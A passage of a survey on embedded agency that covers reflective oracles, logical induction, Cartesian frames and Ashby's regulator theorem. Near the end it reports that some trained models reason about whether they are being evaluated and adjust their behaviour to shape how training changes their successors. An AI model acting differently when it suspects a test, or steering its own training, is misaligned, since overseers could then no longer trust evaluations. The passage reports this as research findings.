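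Demski and Garrabrant note that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five whenever it finds a suitable proof and the ten only by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about the value of both actions and take the action with the higher proven value. Its choice would then depend on which proof it found first. If it searched short proofs first, it would probably take the ten here, because the universe's code directly implies that the ten pays more. In a more complicated universe, the direct proof might be much longer than the circular one.

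An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To work out the expected value of taking the ten, it may calculate the probability of each result given that it takes the ten:

P(result | ten) = P(result and ten) / P(ten).

If the agent is sure that it will take the five, this is 0/0. A designer could avoid the division by zero by making the agent pick a bill at random 1% of the time. But the agent would then learn what happens when it picks at random, which may differ from what happens when it chooses deliberately. For example, if a technician switches off any agent that behaves erratically and takes its money, the ten will seem worthless.

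### Reflective oracles

Two agents that try to predict each other can also reach a contradiction without any proofs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to show heads, the second will show tails, but then the first would show tails, and so on. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

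Game theorists let players randomize. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and in the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show heads with probability 1/2. But the description of a game has to list its players separately from the rest of the world. An embedded agent is given no such list and encounters other agents as part of its environment, along with rocks and clouds. Fallenstein and her coauthors wanted a theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world.

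They imagined a device O, the oracle, that answers questions about programs. The programs may toss coins, and they may also consult O. A question consists of a program M, which always outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle is reflective if it always follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, O answers 0.
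- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either 0 or 1, and may choose at random with any odds.

Now let M be a program that queries O on whether M will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of O's answer. If O returns 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 1/2, 1 − q is greater than 1/2, so O must always return 1, which would make q equal to 1. If q is greater than 1/2, the same reasoning would make q equal to 0. So q must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule lets O answer at random.

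This is the fixed point of 1 − x, the function that also described the liar sentence. O's probability of answering 1 depends on the threshold in M's query. If the threshold is 30% instead of 50%, M has to output 1 exactly 30% of the time, so O has to answer 1 with probability 70%.

If a program asks the oracle O whether its own probability q of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then outputs O's answer, q can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1. More than one reflective oracle therefore satisfies the rules.

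To prove that at least one reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues described a possible oracle by two infinite lists. One list gives the probability that O answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The three rules use the programs' probabilities to determine which probabilities are permitted for O's answers, and following each program for one step uses those answer probabilities to revise the programs' probabilities. For example, suppose a program asks O a question that O answers with 1 with probability q, then continues as N after a 0 and as N′ after a 1. Its revised probability is (1 − q) times N's probability plus q times that of N′. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, a pair of lists that these revisions can leave unchanged.

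Brouwer's theorem, which Simon used for his election forecasts, does not apply here, because O's answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passes p. In the first section, a similar jump in drivers' behaviour made an accurate forecast of a traffic jam impossible. The third rule fills in the jump by letting the oracle answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1 when the program's probability is exactly p. A vertical line then fills the gap in the graph of permitted answers, so the graph must meet the diagonal. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, later extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a fixed point in such cases. Similarly, a forecast of exactly 50% would be accurate if drivers who read it produced a jam half the time.

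An agent can use the oracle to make choices. In the five-and-ten problem, let the ten be worth 1 and the five 1/2. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of the ten − value of the five + 1) / 2 = (1 − 1/2 + 1) / 2 = 3/4,

and asks O whether this is more than 1/2. Since O has to answer 1, the agent takes the ten. But the designer has to supply a program for what would happen if the agent's output were replaced by each alternative. The agent that searched for proofs went wrong because it had no such program. Reflective oracles allow the world model to contain the agent, but they don't explain where its knowledge of the alternatives comes from.

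When several of these agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. All the randomness in the agents' choices comes from the oracle's random answers.

### A grain of truth

AIXI's hypotheses leave out any world that contains AIXI, and game theorists have a similar problem with players who learn about each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player responds optimally to its own beliefs and those beliefs give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The second condition is the realizability assumption applied to other players.

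It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. If a player expects the opponent to use one of these strategies, the best response is also in the set. Once the set includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. Before 2016, researchers had solved the problem only for small sets like this one.

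Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with the set of all strategies that a program can follow by consulting a fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as the optimal strategy of an AIXI-like agent whose hypotheses are all the environments computable with the same oracle. Several such agents can therefore live in the same world, each with hypotheses that contain the others.

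These agents may still fail to learn if they don't know what game they are playing. In one example from the same work, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its play in response to the other's. But each starts out nearly certain that departing from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so neither tries. In the previous section, AIXI kept pressing the left button for the same reason.

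Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. From time to time, such an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true, which makes it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

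No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 to a question. A second program could use this estimate on a question about its own output, then output the opposite of the likelier answer. The second program would always produce the same output, so O would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which, so the second program would make O's answer wrong.

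At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can guess that another program will run forever, and change its guess if the other stops. To approximate an oracle, Leike and colleagues search through tables of answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k questions, with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and the search checks it by running the relevant programs for k steps. If a table has no consistent extension, the search goes back and tries another. It goes back to each stage only finitely many times, so the entries eventually converge.

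*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this line of work and clarifies its limits. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but others are not, because any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. The theory also requires all players to use the same oracle, an assumption the paper calls critical but hard to justify.

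The assumption matters, for example, when two robots meet on a narrow road. Each can pass on its left or its right, and they avoid a collision if both choose the same side. "Both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, so each corresponds to a reflective oracle. If one robot consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, each predicts the other wrongly and they collide. The agents therefore also need to share an oracle before they meet, and the theory doesn't explain how they come to share it.

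Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for their self-predicting agents. When such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperates. Agents in the 2015 theory defect because each holds the other's choice fixed when comparing its own actions.

### Logical induction

A reflective oracle answers at once, however much computation the answer would normally require. Real reasoners are often uncertain about facts they could work out with more time. For example, someone may not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although a computer can find out. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. A perfect reasoner would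 therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced this standard with one a computer can meet. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, and traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Meanwhile, a separate process gradually proves more theorems.

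A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices. Suppose that every day the reasoner sells shares in some sentence for 40 cents and shares in its negation for 45 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 85 cents. Exactly one of them is worth $1, so the trader gains 15 cents a day at no risk. The sum of a logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation must therefore approach $1.

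The trader in this example profits before anyone has proved either sentence, because the definition values the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only after a proof would measure whether sentences are provable. A sentence that T can neither prove nor refute and its negation would then both be worth nothing. In a logical inductor, such sentences can keep prices above zero.

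A logical inductor can assign reasonable probabilities to facts it has not yet computed, such as the digits of π. If it kept selling shares that pay $1 if "the nth digit is a 7" for 5 cents, a trader could buy 100 of them for $5 and expect to receive about $10. If the traders have no quick way to predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved many such results from the single requirement that no trader can exploit the prices, and they gave an algorithm that meets it.

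The algorithm has to set prices based on the traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. For example, a trader might bet on the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader should buy. Otherwise it is false and the trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders, so the definition requires orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys ten shares at 49 cents and sells ten at 51 cents must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices for all sentences at once.

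### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Let χₙ be the sentence "On day n, the price of χₙ is below 50 cents." Suppose the price of χₙ on day n were below 49 cents for infinitely many n. χₙ would be true on each of those days, so a trader who bought a share each time would gain more than 51 cents per share. That trader could exploit the market, which is impossible, so the price can be below 49 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument rules out prices above 51 cents on infinitely many days, and it works for any narrower range around 50 cents, so the price converges to 50 cents.

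On each day the sentence is still either true or false. If the price is 49.99 cents, anyone who can read it exactly knows that the sentence is true and worth $1. The traders can't exploit this because they respond to prices only with limited precision. The reasoner therefore learns its own probabilities only approximately. Like MacKay's onlookers, an outside observer can be sure of something about the reasoner that the reasoner can't consistently be sure of.

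This example also shows that a logical inductor must be slower than its traders. If a trader could calculate the exact prices in advance, it could buy χₙ on days when the price was below 50 cents and sell it on other days, gaining at least 50 cents each time. It could also limit its possible losses by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next. So although a logical inductor can reason about its own prices, none of the traders that test those prices can compute them in time.

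A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 80%, it already gives that sentence a probability of about 80% or more. It can therefore infer from its future belief in a sentence that the sentence is probably true, whereas Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from inferring that a sentence is true because the system will prove it.

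Its trust in proofs is similar. Suppose the inductor works with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that these axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that, for any computable function f, such as f(n) = 10ⁿ, the inductor's probability that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1, because neither that statement nor its negation contradicts the axioms.

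These results have limits, several of which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and the algorithm uses its resources very inefficiently. It also doesn't make decisions, including about what to think about next. A logical inductor can reason about the program that computes its prices, but its definition doesn't mention the computer that runs the program, so logical induction doesn't solve the anvil problem.

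Demski and colleagues found further difficulties when they tried to build a decision-maker on logical induction. The early prices can be almost anything, so an agent should not commit to plans based on them. On any given day, the standard algorithm prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced. The reasoner can therefore have beliefs about each of its beliefs but not about all of them together, much as von Neumann's machine could not hold a tape that described all of it. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for the longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such rules would allow a more realistic theorem about agents that trust their successors.

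## 2018 to 2026: embedded agency and models that contain the agent

In late 2018, Demski and Garrabrant grouped the problems of the last two sections under the name "embedded agency" in a series of illustrated posts that became their survey. They argued that the anvil problem, the Löbian obstacle and the five-and-ten problem all arise because standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside its world.

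### Alexei and Emmy

The survey compares two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Alexei is a dualistic agent, and AIXI is a mathematical model of such an agent.

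Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications that this creates:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her world.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

These complications are connected. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which outputs are hers. Demski and Garrabrant used the list to sort the open problems into four clusters: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

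Decision theory is about what it means to choose the best action when the agent's action is just another fact about the world. It includes the five-and-ten problem and a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that rewards him for honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, Alice seems to do best by showing it, since p is then 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she shows every low card, he knows that a hidden card is high. She then loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob answers 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents each time.

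Alice should therefore commit to secrecy before she looks at the card. An agent that follows updateless decision theory always does what its earlier self would have committed it to do. Demski and Garrabrant object that the earlier self would have to foresee every possible situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes one, and wants its goals to survive. The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for such an agent to justify trust in its successor. But an agent that trusts without justification can put a task off forever, because it is always sure its later self will do it. The first agent may also be unable to state its goals exactly, and a successor that pursues an approximate goal can magnify the error. For instance, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a less skilled team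 than he expected from their heights.

Subsystem alignment is about conflicts between parts of one agent. An agent whose goal is to save the world might assign part of itself to making money, and that part might propose plans that raise money by damaging the world. Such a part can also arise unintentionally, because a search through a large enough set of programs may find one that pursues its own goal.

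### Small agents in large worlds

The remaining cluster, embedded world-models, includes naturalized induction and the grain of truth problem. Emmy can't store a detailed model of her world, so her hypotheses usually leave out the true world and realizability fails. Bayesian learning still limits how much worse she can predict than any hypothesis she considers, even a false one. If she initially gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/8, her total prediction loss will exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂ 8, or three bits.

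Her beliefs can still swing forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in another. Suppose a coin is fair, but Emmy considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 60/40, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If she starts with even odds, she will be about 58 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis when heads are ten ahead, and 58 to 1 against it when tails are ten ahead. If the tosses never end, both situations recur infinitely often.

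Emmy also needs models at several levels of detail. She can't follow every atom in a room, so she thinks about tables and chairs, and her goals may refer to them. If she later adopts a better model in which the things she values don't appear, she has to work out what her goals now mean. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

An agent that modeled the world in every detail would have to model itself in every detail, so its self-model would be as big as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This is compatible with Kleene's theorem, by which a program can have access to its entire source code, because a program's code is much smaller than its complete state.

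Suppose an agent has ten bits of memory, and the rest of its world is a lamp that can be on or off. The agent has 1,024 possible states, while the whole world, agent included, has 2,048. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one state of the agent must correspond to two or more states of the whole. Adding memory doesn't help, because the memory is also part of the whole. With 11 bits, the agent has 2,048 states and the whole has 4,096.

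Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a general theorem of this kind. No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system involves chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the reason. The observer can't tell apart two states of the whole system that leave the observer's own part the same, and at least one such pair always exists. In the example, the lamp could be on or off while the agent's ten bits stayed the same. This argument doesn't depend on counting, so it applies even to an agent with infinite memory.

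The agent can still know whether the lamp is on if it copies the lamp's state into one of its bits and the copying never fails. That bit is then 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, so the agent's state determines the state of the whole system. The bit and the lamp disagree in half of the 2,048 states, and these states never occur after copying. Breuer's theorem covers them as well. If one of them did occur, the agent's record would be wrong, but its memory would be the same as in a state where the record was right.

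What an agent can know about its world therefore depends on which states can occur. In a world with reversible laws, where two different states never turn into the same one, it also depends on the agent's starting state. Suppose the agent's bit flips if the lamp is on. If the bit starts at 0, it ends up matching the lamp. But if it could have started at either 0 or 1, a final value of 1 could mean that the lamp is on, or that the lamp is off and the bit started at 1. The agent can't prepare by resetting an unknown bit to 0 on its own, because that would turn two states into one.

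Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study such limits in a deterministic world of classical particles. They specify which part of an observer's physical state serves as its record and what is known about the observer's initial state. In one example, positions and momenta each have three possible values. The observer's record is its own position, which starts at a known value, while its momentum could be anything. After the observer interacts with an object, the record shows the object's position before the interaction and its momentum afterwards, but not both at the same moment.

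Gonda and colleagues proved that an observer that starts with only partial information can learn at most half of an object's variables, even if its record is its complete physical state. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a similar limit in quantum mechanics, but this model doesn't use quantum mechanics. The limits are generally stricter for predictions about an object's future than for inferences about its past. To interpret its record, however, an observer has to know what interaction took place and which initial states were possible. Gonda and colleagues treat this as background information that the record need not contain, so unlike the agent in the ring of cells, their observers don't have to discover how their records relate to the world.

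Two other results concern properties instead of states. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses a version of Cantor's theorem to argue that no system with more than one property can express all its own properties. If a property is any set of states, a system with three states has eight properties, too many for each to be represented by a different state. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* considers how an observer could check that it observes a property without error. The observer could ask a perfect observer, but would then have to check that it observed the answer without error.

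Source code is different because it can stay fixed while the program runs. A program with 1,000 bits of code and a million bits of memory can store a complete copy of its code. But it can't use part of that memory to keep a current record of all million bits if the rest can vary independently. An agent could also hold an exact description of a world far larger than itself. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, it might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. For example, the starting state "one black cell in a white grid of a million cells" and a short rule for changing the cells together determine everything that will happen in the grid, but listing the cells' colours at some later time could take a million bits.

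Part of a system cannot have a different state for every possible state of the whole if the rest can vary while that part stays the same. The part can still contain the rules for the whole, including its own code. It then has to calculate what follows from them, and it may run out of time, as AIXItl does, or face a question about its own behaviour that no program can always answer.

### More than one boundary

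In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) asked what happens if a theorist divides the same world into agent and environment in different ways. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a rule that gives one possible world for each combination. For the computer that heats a house while the residents open and close a window, one frame is this table:

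| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat** | heated, open | heated, closed |
| **Don't heat** | unheated, open | unheated, closed |

The same four worlds can be arranged in other frames. If the residents are the agent, the rows and columns swap. If the computer and the residents together are the agent, the table has four rows and one column, because nothing outside the agent can vary. This combined agent can ensure that the heating is on and the window closed, which neither the computer nor the residents can do alone.

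Garrabrant defined observation in terms of an agent's options, without using an input channel. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has one that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when the fact is false. In the table, the computer can't observe the window because it has no option such as "heat only if the window is closed". A window sensor would add that option and "heat only if the window is open", giving the table four rows.

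An agent controls a fact if it has one option that makes the fact true and another that makes it false, whatever the environment does. Garrabrant proved that no agent can both observe and control the same fact. Such an agent would have an option that made the fact false if it was true and true if it was false, which is the liar's equation again. The household therefore can't observe the window, which it controls, though a computer with a sensor can.

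Frames make the choice of boundary explicit, but a theorist still has to supply the table, including the results of options the agent doesn't take. The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong because it had no reliable source for those results.

### Finding a program in a physical world

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she had developed with Alexander Appel, in which an agent may use a set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian would use one. An agent can hold a hypothesis such as "every even-numbered bit is 0" without assuming anything about the odd-numbered bits. It judges each action by the worst expected result that the hypothesis allows. Suppose one bet pays $1 if the next even-numbered bit is 0, and another pays $2 if the next odd-numbered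 bit is 0. Under this hypothesis, the first bet pays $1 and the second has a worst expected payoff of $0, so the agent takes the first.

This helps an agent that is smaller than its world, because its hypotheses can be true without being complete. For example, the agent can learn that the even-numbered bits follow a pattern even if the odd-numbered bits depend on something too complicated for it to model.

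In physicalism, the other half of the theory, Kosoy's hypotheses describe the physical world together with the outputs of programs, without giving the agent a special place. Roughly, a program is running somewhere if the physical facts there depend on its output. When someone enters 7 × 8 into a pocket calculator, the multiplication is running there because the display depends on the answer, but a stone on the same desk would be the same whatever the answer was. The agent knows its own source code, and it is located wherever that code is running. A hypothesis can therefore describe a world that continues after an anvil has destroyed the agent's computer. AIXI's hypotheses cannot distinguish that world from one that ends when the computer is destroyed.

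The theory has a strange consequence, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. The agent's goals can depend on which programs run, but running another program can never make things worse by the agent's standards. Such an agent could not, for example, aim to prevent anyone from simulating a person in pain. Many people would share that aim, so the principle is a serious limitation for a general theory of agents.

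### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues put the agent into its hypotheses more directly, by making it predict its own actions along with everything else. They call such a hypothesis a universe, to distinguish it from an environment, which takes the agent's actions as given. Like Solomonoff, they give more weight to shorter descriptions, and this links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. Suppose describing one agent's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two different agents might need 2,000 bits, whereas a universe with two copies of the same agent needs 1,000 bits and perhaps ten more for "use this twice". The universe with two copies therefore starts with 2⁹⁹⁰ times the weight of the other.

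Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can also cooperate with a player that resembles it less closely. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

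Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of its world should consider its similarities to the other player when it chooses. Philosophers have long disputed this, and the mathematics doesn't settle it. Meulemans and colleagues do prove that if agents reason this way, and each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents approach an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each agent does approximately the best it can given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

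That condition is the grain of truth problem, extended so that the agent's hypotheses must also cover the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists and call it the Reflective Universal Inductor. It can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and they present it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

The theory still describes life as a series of turns, in which the agent picks an action from a fixed list and receives an observation and a reward. A hypothesis has to predict the agent's choices but need not describe the hardware that produces them. This deals with some of Emmy's difficulties but does not account for her lack of input and output channels.

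### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, compared the sizes of three kinds of model, looking in each case for the smallest one that predicts as well as possible. An environment model predicts observations for any series of actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any series of observations. A joint model, inspired by embedded agency, predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. The smallest model of each kind treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

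Their example is an environment with one hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent reads the bit, with some fixed probability of error, say 10%. If an agent resets the bit and reads 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 90%. If it then holds and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 98.8%, and a third reading of 1 raises it to 99.9%. After these three readings, the probability that the agent will read 1 after another hold is 82%, 89.0% and 89.9% respectively. An agent could keep holding and reading 1 forever, and each reading would change this probability, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

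The agent in the example is a simple controller with three memory states. It resets the bit and then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting, and otherwise it resets at once. With this controller the joint model needs only five states:

- The controller is about to reset, so its beliefs about the old bit no longer matter.
- It is about to hold for the first time, and the probability that the bit is 1 is 90%.
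- It is about to hold for the first time, and the probability is 10%.
- It is about to hold again after two readings of 1, and the probability is 98.8%.
- It is about to hold again after a 0 and then a 1, and the probability is 50%.

Including the agent in the model reduces an infinite number of states to five. The joint model can be this small, despite the argument that an agent can't fit inside its own head, because it leaves out everything the controller never does. For example, it doesn't predict what would happen if the controller held ten times in a row. Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to what this controller does. It has the same five states plus a sixth, which it enters permanently after any action the controller wouldn't take at that point.

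To choose between actions, an agent needs predictions even for those it is sure not to take. An agent deciding whether to hold for longer would learn nothing from the joint model, for the same reason that the agent in the five-and-ten problem got 0/0 for taking the ten when it was sure to take the five. The small joint model is useful for predicting an agent whose behaviour is already fixed, but the infinite environment model is better for comparing alternatives.

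The controller's three memory states are also too few to track the joint model's five. A designer could give it five without changing its behaviour. It could then follow the joint model exactly, because the current state, latest action and latest reading always determine the next state. Such a controller would contain the best possible model of its own interaction with the environment. This doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem, since the controller would still be uncertain about the hidden bit.

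### Current systems and current researchers

Some AI systems already represent their own situation, though nobody built them on these theories. OpenAI found that, by the end of a model's capabilities training, its reasoning about how it was being trained or tested was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can also recognize such an evaluation but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for obeying every instruction. According to the forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions produced by the same training, and some describe those versions as their future selves. The post adds that an agent may be able to explain the consequences of an action without taking them into account when it acts. These cases show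 that the situation Demski and Garrabrant described is real, because a model in training does affect what it or its successors become, and some models reason about this. They also show that a system can represent itself without a solution to naturalized induction. But they don't confirm any particular theory, because none of the constructions in this section predicts how often a trained network will suspect a test, and a network's written reasoning may not reflect the model of itself, if any, that guides its behaviour.

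Baltieri and colleagues suggest using their distinctions to examine trained networks. A researcher who finds an internal state that predicts the next observation could ask whether the state is part of a model of the environment or of a model of the network and its environment together.

Since MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, researchers at several other institutions have carried on the work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* comes mostly from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and Hutter, now at Google DeepMind, is a coauthor. Hutter has also worked with Wyeth on embedded versions of AIXI, and Demski has continued to study how agents can trust their successors. Baltieri, at the Tokyo company Araya, works with coauthors in Japan and Britain. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded some of his work, and the group thanks Garrabrant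 for feedback. Gonda and his coauthors, in Innsbruck and Barcelona, approach embedded observers from the foundations of physics, and they hope that the limits on such observers will help explain the uncertainty in quantum theory.

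## 1970 to 2025: Ashby's regulator theorem and its return in alignment research

Theories of embedded agency usually assume that an agent has a world model and ask what the model can contain. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant claimed to answer a separate question, whether a capable agent needs a model at all. Their paper was about regulators, devices that act to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. They wrote that designers had treated making a model as optional, and that their theorem made it compulsory. They also concluded that the brain has to model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

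### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. The states of the system have fixed probabilities, and regulators differ in how likely they are to take each action in each state.

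Conant and Ashby first described good regulation as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes. But their proof uses a different criterion, the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. A regulator is optimal if no other way of choosing actions gives a lower H(Z). According to the theorem, the state of the system determines the action of the simplest optimal regulator, so R = h(S) for some function h.

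Suppose a computer controls the heating and cooling of a room. The weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and the cooling unit switches itself off at 20°C. The table gives the room's temperature for each combination:

| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat** | 20° | 25° | 30° |
| **Do nothing** | 15° | 20° | 25° |
| **Cool** | 15° | 20° | 20° |

The computer heats on cold days and does nothing on mild days. On hot days it tosses a coin to decide whether to cool or do nothing. The room is then at 20° with probability 5/6 and at 25° with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Harwood (2024) gets the same figures from a similar table in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. If the computer always cools on hot days, the room is always at 20° and the entropy is zero.

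The proof generalizes this step. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could take the action leading to the likelier outcome more often and the other less often. This would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only between actions that lead to the same outcome.

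On mild days, for example, doing nothing and cooling both give 20°, so the computer can choose between them at random and still be optimal. Conant and Ashby counted such randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, two optimal regulators remain. Both heat on cold days and cool on hot days, but on mild days one does nothing and the other cools. In both, the action is a function of the weather, as the theorem requires.

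### Less than the title claims

The title refers to every good regulator, but the computer that tosses a coin on mild days is a good regulator whose action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that the theorem allows such regulators. Their idea of simplicity was also narrow. Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator without randomness may be harder to build than one with some.

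The word "model" is a bigger problem. Conant and Ashby wrote in their abstract that the simplest and most successful regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that the two match one to one. But one of the optimal regulators above cools on both mild and hot days, so its action doesn't show which kind of day it was. Thobani gives an extreme case, in which the ground around a golf hole slopes so that the ball always rolls in. A putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position only because a constant counts as a function, so the putter does not model the hole in any useful sense.

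Conant and Ashby discussed many kinds of model, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They remarked that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title. They still thought their own definition identified a case worth stating.

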